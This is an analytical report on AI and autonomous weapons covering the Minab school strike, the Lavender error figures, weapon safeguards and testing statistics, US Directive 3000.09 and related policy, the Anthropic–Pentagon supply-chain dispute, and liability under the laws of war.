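Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry described a series of failures to Bloomberg (*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The target database still listed the school as part of a Revolutionary Guard base, although satellite images from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. One analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but logged them in a system that did not connect to the main targeting database. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, which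 left little time to check targets. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, which had lost most of their staff, reviewed the site.

Accounts of AI's role have changed. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that people familiar with the campaign blamed humans and not AI. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg later said that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on the AI in Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and helps commanders manage targets. Staff expected Maven to flag stale information, though it is unclear why. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

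CNN's sources gave a different account, summarised in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain warnings about outdated intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". The two accounts may concern different software. If both are right, some staff relied on a computer to warn them, while others ignored the warnings they received.

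Neither account involves software misidentifying the school as a military building from imagery. Over-reliance on Maven has been reported as a contributing cause but not established, because the evidence comes from unnamed officials and the Pentagon has not published its findings. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that officials intended to withhold the report until after the elections, and the Pentagon had not released it by early December.

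The UN mission found that the failure to update the database and verify the target "went beyond mere negligence", according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. This judgement did not depend on AI. The mission used a "reasonable grounds to believe" standard, which is lower than a criminal court's. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

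The Minab strike resulted mainly from human error. An autonomous weapon sent to destroy that building would have relied on the same bad data, but software might have helped earlier. In 2022, Lewis and Ilachinski proposed programs that compare old and new images of a target and point out changes. Since the strike, Palantir has reportedly added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, and it has already caught some anomalies. AI can therefore help protect civilians without choosing targets itself.

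### What machines may miss

Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that machines can't understand the subtle clues that reveal human intentions. A man running towards a checkpoint may be attacking it or fleeing from someone else, and a soldier might tell which from his face or what he is shouting.

Soldiers, too, often mistake harmless people for threats. Lewis notes several cases in Afghanistan in which US troops killed people who seemed threatening and later turned out to be mentally ill or impaired. But soldiers sometimes avoid this mistake. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a helicopter crew who saw two figures digging in a road, apparently planting a bomb. The crew didn't need to fire urgently, so they moved to another angle and saw that the figures were children. Engineers could probably program a weapon to take a second look,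 but it would be harder to program it to recognise every situation that calls for one.

In its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch replied to Arkin that emotions restrain soldiers as well as provoke them. A machine without emotions won't take revenge, but it also won't feel pity or refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Nobody knows which effect is larger, partly because armies investigate some wrongful shootings but rarely record when soldiers decide not to shoot.

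The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, has a different objection. It argues that users of an autonomous weapon can't easily judge whether a particular attack is lawful, because they don't know exactly when and where the weapon will strike. A low average error rate wouldn't fully answer this objection, because a commander couldn't infer from it whether today's target has a school bus beside it. Lewis replies that governments should care more about how many civilians die than about who makes the final decision to fire, and that people can exercise control earlier, when they plan an operation. His reply is persuasive if the planners know the area well, which they did not in Minab.

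Human Rights Watch also warns that biased software could disproportionately harm people of colour, women and people with disabilities. For instance, image-recognition software trained on few images of people using crutches might mistake the crutches for weapons. Most of the evidence for such bias comes from civilian software, such as face recognition, and no military has published an autonomous weapon's error rates by demographic group. Human soldiers have prejudices too, though not all the same ones. In many wars, men of fighting age would probably be most at risk, because they look most like the targets.

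### Lavender

Critics of autonomous weapons often cite a 10% error rate for Lavender, an Israeli system used in the Gaza war. The figure comes from an April 2024 investigation in +972 Magazine by the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's residents, scored how likely each person was to be a militant, and at its peak marked about 37,000 people as suspects. Officers checked a sample of several hundred names and judged about 90% of them correct, and the army then approved wide use of the list. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

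The Israeli military disputes this account. It denies using AI to identify militants, and describes Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence.

The 10% figure is the share of names on Lavender's list that the officers who checked them judged to be wrong. Even if the officers are right, this is not the error rate of an autonomous weapon, because Lavender was a decision-support system and people made the final decision to attack, however hastily. The figure also doesn't measure how often a weapon hit the wrong person, or whether the suspect was at home when the bomb fell.

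The 10% figure is the share of marked names that were wrong, not the share of civilians who were wrongly marked. If it is correct, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 of the 37,000 people it listed. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, so that is roughly one in 600 of those who were not militants.

The 10% also excludes bystanders, who may have accounted for far more deaths. According to the officers, commanders early in the war allowed strikes that they expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. In a hypothetical 100 strikes that each killed 15 bystanders, as the reported limit allowed, 1,500 bystanders would have died, compared with ten people whom Lavender had wrongly marked. This suggests that the limit on bystander deaths could matter much more than the software's accuracy, including for an autonomous weapon operating under the same limit.

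### Deaths per attack and total deaths

A weapon that kills fewer civilians in each attack can still kill more civilians over a whole war, because total deaths also depend on the number of attacks:

total civilian deaths = number of attacks × average civilian deaths per attack

The table shows an invented example.

| | Attacks | Deaths per attack | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human forces | 100 | 2 | 200 |
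| Autonomous weapons, same number of attacks | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Autonomous weapons, twice as many attacks | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| Autonomous weapons, three times as many attacks | 300 | 1 | 300 |

If an autonomous weapon halves civilian deaths per attack but the number of attacks triples, total civilian deaths rise by half. The total falls only if the number of attacks less than doubles.

Lewis and Ilachinski also distinguish the amount of harm from the rate of harm, but they define the rate as the share of strikes that harm any civilians. By that measure, a strike that kills one civilian counts the same as the strike on Minab. A force could lower its rate and still kill more civilians if the strikes that harmed civilians killed more people each time.

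Critics have good reason to expect more attacks. Cheap weapons allow an army to strike targets that are not worth an expensive missile or a pilot's life. *Losing Humanity* warned that leaders might go to war more readily if fewer of their own soldiers were at risk. The expendability that Arkin values allows an army to be more patient in each attack, but it also makes it easier to attack more often.

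The Iran campaign shows how faster tools can increase the number of attacks. Maven cut work on target lists from hours to several minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Airwars found that the campaign struck more sites in its opening days than recent US or Israeli campaigns, including in Gaza (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). This is evidence about decision support, not autonomous weapons, and political leaders had demanded a massive attack. But preparing the lists by hand would have made that demand harder to meet.

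If three small drones replace one artillery barrage on a village, the number of attacks triples, but the number of deaths may fall. The National Security Commission on AI had this substitution in mind when it warned about unguided weapons. The effect on civilians depends on whether armies use autonomous weapons instead of more destructive ones or in addition to them, and armies at war often do both.

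### What a fair comparison would need

Lewis recommends that states compare how often autonomous and other weapons attack the wrong people. The law requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians, so if autonomous weapons proved safer, he argues, states might be obliged to use them in some circumstances.

A fair comparison would need autonomous weapons and human forces to carry out the same missions. An autonomous weapon that only hunts submarines would kill very few civilians compared with infantry fighting in a city, but that would be little evidence that it chooses targets well. Both forces would also need the same rules on how certain they must be before firing and how many bystander deaths commanders will accept. Otherwise, a difference in civilian deaths might be due to their orders.

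Someone would then have to investigate who died, preferably by visiting the site and speaking to witnesses. A weapon's own log is a poor substitute, because software that mistakes a farmer for a soldier will record a successful attack on a soldier. Investigators would also need to study many attacks. If human forces attacked the wrong people in 2% of attacks and autonomous weapons did so in 1%, investigators would need about 2,300 attacks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

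No military has published data comparing civilian deaths from autonomous weapons with those from human forces. The suspected autonomous attacks at Zaporizhzhia and Bakhmut are far too few for a comparison, and nobody outside the armies knows how many similar attacks harmed no civilians. The best figures for human forces cover particular wars and years, and often rely on secret records. Armies could start by showing soldiers and software the same images on a test range, which would at least compare how well each recognizes what the images show. But soldiers on a range are not exhausted or afraid for their lives, so the test could miss the weaknesses that Arkin expects machines to avoid.

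Self-driving cars show how useful better data on autonomous weapons would be. Lewis cited a 2015 study that found that early self-driving cars were five times as likely to crash as ordinary cars, although they were not at fault in any of the crashes. Waymo has since published figures, covering many millions of miles, that show its cars having far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities. Autonomous weapons might improve in the same way, but because enemies have much more reason to deceive them than other drivers have to deceive a self-driving car, and will keep looking for ways to do it, one year's record would be a less reliable guide to the next.

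## Which safeguards reduce the risk, and how can they be tested?

Armies are already testing autonomous weapons in war, but no data has been published on how many civilians these weapons kill. Civilians' safety therefore depends on the limits engineers build into each weapon and on the officials who test and approve it. Each safeguard works against only some failures.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Where it stops working |
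|---|---|---|
| Limits on area and time | A weapon nobody can recall | Civilians inside the area, false position data |
| Military target classes only | Civilian vehicles or people labelled as targets | Armies that use civilian vehicles |
| Aborting when people appear | Bystanders near a real target | People the sensor can't see, the last seconds of flight |
| Shut-off command | Repeated wrong attacks | Jamming, failures too fast for a person |
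| Tamper protection | Altered software | Faults already in the approved software |
| Training | Misplaced trust, use in the wrong setting | Too little time or information |

### Limits built into the weapon

A limit on area and time is probably the most dependable of these safeguards, because it helps even when the recognition software is bad. Suppose a truck-hunting drone wrongly flags 0.5% of the civilian trucks it sees, and an area has 20 civilian trucks per square kilometre. If the drone searches 50 square kilometres, it will see 1,000 civilian trucks and flag about five, any of which it might attack. If the commander confines it to 5 square kilometres, it will flag about one every two missions, and it will flag none over a strip of front line with no civilian trucks.

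A geographic limit works only if the weapon can determine its position correctly. An enemy can transmit false satellite-navigation signals so that a drone outside its permitted area calculates that it is inside. Comparing the ground with stored images, as the Molniya drones apparently could, helps unless snow or bombing has changed the landscape. A timer is a useful backup because false position signals don't affect an independent clock. Designers must also decide what the drone does when its time runs out, because a drone that lands with a live warhead becomes unexploded ordnance.

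If designers restrict targets to tanks, radars and other military equipment, the software does not have to classify people as fighters or civilians. Designers can also require two sensors to agree, such as a camera that recognises a missile launcher and a receiver that detects its radar. If each is wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in one in 10,000 cases on average. This check would not protect a family living beside a real launcher, because both sensors would have identified the launcher correctly.

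A military is likely to loosen this restriction once its enemy starts hiding supplies in ordinary vans. Adding vans to the list of permitted targets may take only a software update, so the strength of the restriction depends on the rules about who can change the list.

An abort rule, which makes a weapon turn away if it detects people as it approaches, could help protect a family beside a launcher. But the weapon can't detect people indoors, and it needs time to turn. Three seconds before impact, a drone flying at 30 metres per second is 90 metres away and may be able to swerve, while a missile flying at 300 metres per second is 900 metres away, where a person may cover too few pixels to detect. An enemy who learns of the rule could also keep people or dummies beside every tank. The attacker would then be tempted to switch the rule off, leaving real bystanders without that protection.

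A shut-off command needs a working radio link and someone who notices the fault in time. Engineers can instead design the weapon to attack only while it receives a permission signal, much as many trains brake if the driver releases a handle. But an enemy that jams heavily could then stop every attack, and avoiding that is a large part of why armies want autonomy. An army could still require the signal near towns and do without it over the front line.

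Digital signatures are the usual protection against tampering. The weapon accepts new software only if it carries a code made with the force's secret key, so a saboteur with a USB stick can't install an altered version. Signatures don't help against corrupted training data, because the force will sign the faulty software itself. Encryption makes it harder for an enemy to study a captured weapon for weaknesses, but it would also hinder investigators. Ukrainian experts could examine how the Zaporizhzhia drones chose targets only because nobody had encrypted the software. A protected log that an inspector could later unlock would preserve some of that evidence.

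Training can reduce automation bias. The Department of Defense requires the services to teach operators a weapon's limits, including how an enemy might interfere with it. The Patriot crews of 2003 lacked roughly this training. If nobody can recall a weapon, training matters most for the commander who decides where to release it.

Safeguards protect civilians much better together than alone if they fail for different reasons. In fog, an abort rule and the recognition software may both fail because they use the same camera. A timer doesn't use the camera, so it may add more protection than another program that analyses the same images.

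### What a clean test record proves

If a weapon fails in a share *p* of its attacks, the chance that it completes *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A weapon that fails in 1% of its attacks therefore has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. Testers who see 300 trials without a failure can say, with 95% confidence, that the true failure rate is below 1%.

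Testers find the limit for any number of trials, *n*, by setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p*. When *n* is large, *p* is very close to 3/*n*.

| Trials without a failure | True failure rate is below | Wrong attacks this could still mean in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | up to 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | up to 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | up to 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | up to 1 |

These are upper limits, and the weapon's true failure rate may be much lower. But lowering the limit tenfold takes ten times as many trials. If each trial destroyed a munition with a hypothetical price of $50,000, running 3,000 trials would cost $150 million. One failure in 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and testers would then need about 475 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back below 1%.

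Simulation is far cheaper than live testing, but good results in a simulator don't prove that a weapon will work in the field. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends that the Pentagon give testers and contractors shared, validated simulation tools so that each programme doesn't build its own.

A trial also counts only if the weapon had a chance to mistake civilians or their vehicles for targets. Testers would learn almost nothing about whether a weapon attacks farm trucks from three hundred flights over an empty desert range. To measure the danger to civilians, they would have to put tractors, buses, ambulances and, for some weapons, people carrying tools on the range.

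The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the trials resemble the attacks to come, and this assumption can fail in war in several ways. One is distribution shift, where the battlefield differs from the test range. Suppose a weapon passes 3,000 trials in summer, but a fifth of its missions take place in snow, where it fails 5% of the time. Those missions alone give it an overall failure rate of 1%, ten times the limit the tests seemed to establish.

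Enemies also look for the conditions that testers missed. If a paint pattern fools the software, and something like it appears in one scene in 10,000, testers running 3,000 random trials have about a 74% chance of never seeing it. An enemy who discovers the pattern can paint it on any number of civilian cars. Random trials can't give much protection against this, so testers need a team that deliberately attacks the software, though even a skilled team may miss some weaknesses.

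Software updates are the hardest problem, because a retrained network may behave in unintended new ways. Strictly, testers must then restart the count of clean trials from zero. A test range that runs 20 trials a day needs 150 days to reach 3,000. If commanders want each update within 30 days, the range can complete only 600, which, if all are clean, is enough to show a failure rate below 0.5%. Delaying updates is also dangerous, since Maven's software failed on tanks in Ukraine until developers retrained it.

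Engineers can still use some of the earlier test evidence after an update. They can run recorded images from earlier tests through the new version, and they can keep the timer and the area limit in separate code that the update doesn't touch. Testers first have to know what changed. CNAS wants contracts to make vendors disclose which parts of a system use AI, so that testers don't miss "hidden AI". AI now also writes some of the code. Pentagon guidance that took effect in September 2026 treats AI-generated code as unverified and requires a person to approve AI-made changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

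### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Under the US directive, testing must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt to it. If a weapon cannot complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or ask an operator for instructions. The directive sets no maximum failure rate. It leaves minimum standards of reliability to the under secretary for research and engineering, so officials decide how many trials without a failure are enough, whether 300 or 3,000.

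Senior US defense officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon twice. Before formal development, it needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before it enters service, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The weapon needs a new review if changes to its software, targets, missions, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside the original approval.

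Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are two kinds of autonomous weapon, provided they target only equipment. The first is supervised weapons, such as the Phalanx, that defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or deployed drones against sudden or massed attack. The second is weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic jamming. An autonomous weapon that selects people as targets therefore always needs the review. An autonomous drone that hunts tanks also needs it, because it fits neither exemption.

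The directive doesn't apply to mines, cyber weapons, unguided munitions or systems that are not weapons, so it doesn't cover software that recommends targets to commanders.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for "urgent military need", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any waiver, and to report each year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Much less information has been made public. Human Rights Watch noted in 2023 that it was unclear who decides whether a weapon needs the review. That September, a Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

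The directive's best-known phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is also its vaguest. A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can vary with the weapon, the setting and the type of warfare. The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgment means people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, with care and within the law, but don't have to control it manually.

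A commander who studies a valley, confirms that the villagers have left and releases a tank-hunting drone for 20 minutes could meet this standard without approving any individual attack, and that would be a defensible use of judgment. But the standard might also cover a commander who only looks briefly at a town on a map, because the directive sets no minimum for how long commanders must study an area or how much they must know about it.

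### The January 2026 memo and the missing update

In a memo on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon, also called the Department of War, to become an "AI-first" force. Human Rights Watch wrote in March that the memo had "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgment. The public text (Department of War, 2026) doesn't support that. It mentions neither Directive 3000.09 nor human judgment, and nothing in it cancels the requirement. The Congressional Research Service still described the requirement as current policy in late March.

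Human Rights Watch had better grounds for its wider concern about speed. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas in which staff must eliminate "blockers", and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by law. The directive is policy, not law, so the board might be able to waive parts of it, though this is unclear from the memo. He also told the department's chief AI office to bring existing AI policy into line with the memo, and wanted vendors' newest models in use within 30 days of public release. That target covers all kinds of AI, but if weapons programmes adopted it, testers would have very little time. The memo also has a classified annex.

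In June, after President Trump ordered an update to Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the existing directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). This implies that the directive was still in force. But the official described it poorly, because it sets out how to approve weapons that attack without a person in the loop.

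The update was due in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published it by early December 2026, so the 2023 version is still the latest public text. A law requires the defense secretary to tell congressional committees about changes within 30 days, so Congress could learn of a revision before the public does.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, questioned whether 90 days was long enough to study the risks to American troops. In his letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that enemies might deliberately trigger accidents in hastily fielded weapons, because the United States could lose its bases in an allied country after an accident there. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons, but he would still like Congress to write into law the human role in decisions to use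 force.

Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill would turn the review process into law. The bill would also require that people be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and that the weapon record why it selected each target. A drone with no radio link could hardly meet the intervention requirement, so on this point the bill is much stricter than the directive, which lets a weapon end its own attack.

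The same bill would create a database of failures and near misses. This could be its most useful provision for testing, because near misses are usually more common than deaths and would reveal a fault sooner. The House version is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon. Congress had not finished the final bill by early December.

### Fewer testers, faster approvals

While Congress debates stronger testing rules, the Pentagon has been shrinking the office that would enforce them. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether new weapons work in realistic conditions, and it does so independently of the armed services. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff from 94 to 46, arguing that some of its work was redundant. The latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to Liang. The armed services have their own testers, but they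 work for the organisations that want the weapons.

The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams had also lost most of their staff before the strike on the school in Minab. These teams help commanders find out who lives near a target, though they do not test weapons. Limiting the area where a weapon can operate protects civilians only if the commander knows who lives there.

Funding for autonomous systems has grown over the same period. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion in its 2026 budget request, the first to list these systems separately. The figure covers both armed and unarmed uncrewed vehicles and software, so it overstates spending on autonomous weapons.

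Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that it should begin operating by October 2027 and that the Pentagon plans to choose its first commander by 7 January. The Senate bill would create a similar command with authority over its own operational testing, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. This could bring testers closer to the soldiers who will use the weapons, as CNAS recommends. But it would also make one commander responsible for fielding weapons quickly and for identifying reasons not to field them.

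Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead the project, wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat is the most realistic test and can expose faults that a test range would miss, but it measures harm to civilians only if someone investigates who was hit.

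Hegseth has already shortened the checks on weapons that shoot down drones. Under a September memo, lawyers should finish reviewing a weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and a service may not repeat another's safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk (ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). There is a good case for this, because drones kill people during delays and a second review of an unchanged system may add little. But officials may treat a new location as the same use. A gun that proved safe on a desert base could endanger people under its line of fire if it were moved beside a city.

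### Anthropic's refusal

In February 2026 the Pentagon tried to remove a safeguard set by a supplier, Anthropic. The company had a $200 million contract and was the first to put advanced AI models on the government's classified networks. Anthropic says it had agreed to drop all its limits on military use except two, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". Hegseth's January memo had ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

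Amodei's main public argument was that today's most advanced models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons and would put both troops and civilians at risk. He didn't reject such weapons permanently, and said the company had offered to help make the technology more reliable.

The Pentagon held that the law and the chain of command, not a software company, should determine how the military uses its tools. Officials also feared that Anthropic might train Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered lawful and necessary. This is a reasonable worry for a military, because software that unexpectedly refuses an order during an operation can also get people killed. It is a weaker reason to punish a company that stated its limits in advance, since the Pentagon could have bought a different model.

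Hegseth moved to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" on 27 February. The Pentagon soon turned to OpenAI, which agreed to let the department use its models for any lawful purpose. In March the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

Anthropic sued under two laws and got opposite results, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. In August a federal court in California struck down one version of the supply chain risk label, because the law behind it covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and Anthropic had only enforced its contract in good faith. It also found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other version by two votes to one. That version rests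 on a law covering anyone who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training restrictions into Claude qualified. The judges wrote that what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version of Claude after delivery. The majority relied instead on the company's control over training and future updates.

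On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider its ruling, arguing that it could expose every government contractor to the same treatment (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had announced no decision by then.

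The ruling probably has little immediate effect on civilians. Nobody has shown that Claude was controlling an autonomous weapon, and most such weapons use simpler software. The dispute also showed that one supplier's refusal can achieve little when a competitor will accept the terms. The ruling could matter more over time, because a company that builds its own limits into a model now risks losing its defence business, even if it discloses them.

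### How British policy compares

British policy is similar to the American directive but differs somewhat in emphasis. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It allowed people to provide this either by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand.

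Under the policy, limits set beforehand can be enough, so it could permit a drone to hunt tanks in an empty valley with nobody watching. Britain has also said that it has no fully autonomous weapons and doesn't intend to develop any. How much this rules out depends on what "fully autonomous" means. A House of Lords committee urged the government in 2023 to adopt a formal definition, but the government has declined to do so.

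Semafor reported in 2026 that officials might drop the requirement that people always choose the targets. This requirement is stricter than the wording of the 2022 policy, so officials might be able to drop it with little change to the text. The practical change would be large, because British commanders would then depend on area limits, target classes and test results to prevent attacks that a person can now refuse.

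## Who is responsible, and what rules have states agreed?

International humanitarian law limits how a commander may use any weapon, but not every civilian death is a war crime, or even a breach of the law. Much depends on what people knew before the attack and what they did to prevent a mistake.

### What the law requires before an attack

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty. The United States has not joined it but accepts its basic rules on targeting as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

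The rule of *distinction* allows attacks only on military targets. It also forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that can't be aimed at a specific military target or whose effects can't be limited as the law requires. A commander who releases a tank-hunting munition doesn't know which tank it will hit, but that alone probably doesn't make the attack indiscriminate, provided the commander has good reason to expect that anything it attacks in that place and at that time will be a military target.

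*Proportionality*, the rule against excessive civilian harm, is harder to apply. If a tank is known to be beside a house, a commander can estimate both the civilian harm and the military advantage of striking it. If the tank could be anywhere in a valley, the commander has to consider the worst place the weapon might strike it, perhaps beside a clinic, or shrink the search area to exclude such places.

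It is less clear whether the estimate must include the chance that the weapon attacks the wrong object. If tests show that 1% of munitions do this, and each wrong attack would kill 20 people, the average is 0.2 deaths per launch. That looks small beside the value of destroying a tank, but 500 launches would kill about 100 people. A commander who counts only the bystanders near real tanks will leave these deaths out of the estimate.

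Attackers must also take *precautions*. They must do everything feasible to check that a target is military, choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. If nobody can recall the weapon, the attack can't be called off after launch, so the checks beforehand matter more. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances. Heavy jamming might therefore justify using a drone without a radio link, while a commander with clear communications might have to choose one that a person could still divert.

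Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Commanders rely on this review because they can't examine the software themselves. But a review of last year's software may be of little use for judging a retrained version. The Cove, an Australian Army discussion forum, has published a proposal for a new review when someone updates or replaces the model in a decision-support system. Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties. In September 2026 France and the United States told the other parties that the review of modified weapons needed more work, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

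### Who is liable for a bus?

Suppose surveillance shows enemy tanks in a valley and no civilian traffic. A commander orders a tank-hunting munition to search five square kilometres for 20 minutes, and an operator launches it. The weapon has passed its tests and legal review, but nobody can recall it after launch. A bus turns into the valley from a side road, the software misidentifies it as a tank, and the munition hits it, killing 20 passengers.

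The operator has probably committed no war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, generally requires both intent and knowledge. A person must mean to cause a result, such as a civilian's death, or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". This operator meant to destroy tanks and had no reason to expect a bus.

The answer could change if the operator had seen the bus before launch and knew that the software often mislabelled buses. Taking such a known risk is recklessness. The Rome Statute's wording seems to require something closer to certainty, but in the 2003 Galić judgment the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. A national military court might also convict the operator of negligence or of breaking the rules of engagement, which can be easier to prove.

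The commander could be liable for the order itself, under the same test of intent and knowledge. A 1% chance of a wrong attack in one launch is far from certainty, but over 500 such launches the chance of at least one wrong attack is more than 99%. It is unclear whether a court would consider the single launch or the whole series when deciding what the commander knew.

Commanders can also be liable for crimes committed by their subordinates, a doctrine called *command responsibility*. Under Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, they must prevent and punish such crimes. They are responsible if they knew, or had information that should have led them to conclude, that a crime was happening or about to happen, and didn't take feasible steps against it. Under the Rome Statute, the knowledge requirement is met if a military commander "should have known" of the crime, a standard close to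 negligence and much easier to prove than intent.

Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, and here there isn't one. The operator made an honest mistake, and a munition cannot commit a crime. The doctrine therefore probably doesn't cover the strike on the first bus. It might cover a later strike if operators kept launching the weapon on roads where they knew it was likely to hit buses, and the commander let them.

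The Cove's article describes a similar difficulty for commanders who approve targets that AI recommends. They may have 90 seconds to judge the output of a system they did not build and cannot fully audit, and published Australian doctrine doesn't yet specify the standard they must meet. The article still treats Articles 86 and 87 as the legal basis for holding them accountable. This basis is reasonable when a commander can question a recommendation, but harder to apply when the weapon picks the target after launch.

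Developers are even harder to prosecute under international criminal law. A developer can be an accomplice only to someone else's crime, and the Rome Statute generally requires that the accomplice acted for the purpose of assisting it. An engineer who hid test results showing that the software confused buses with tanks might face charges of fraud or negligence under national law. Civil claims can also fail. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the US government and companies that had helped build Aegis, but a US appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because it arose from combat.

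A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if nobody proves that a particular soldier meant harm, but the state must have broken a rule. If everyone took all feasible precautions and the mistake was reasonable, many lawyers would say that the state broke no rule. Suppose a weapon hits a bus. If the state never tested the software on buses, or its reviewers ignored a known fault, the victims' families have a much stronger case. Additional Protocol I makes a state that violates its rules liable to pay compensation if the case demands it.

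Families usually can't enforce that duty themselves and need their own government to take up the claim. Iran did so at the International Court of Justice after Flight 655. In a 1996 settlement, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

In a 2007 article, *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a war crime committed by a sufficiently autonomous weapon. In his view, it would be unfair to blame the programmers, who could not have predicted what the weapon would do after it had learned from experience, especially if they had warned that it might choose wrong targets. It would also be unfair to blame the commander, who did not control its choice, and punishing the machine would be meaningless. Others call this problem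 the *responsibility gap*. Sparrow believed that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

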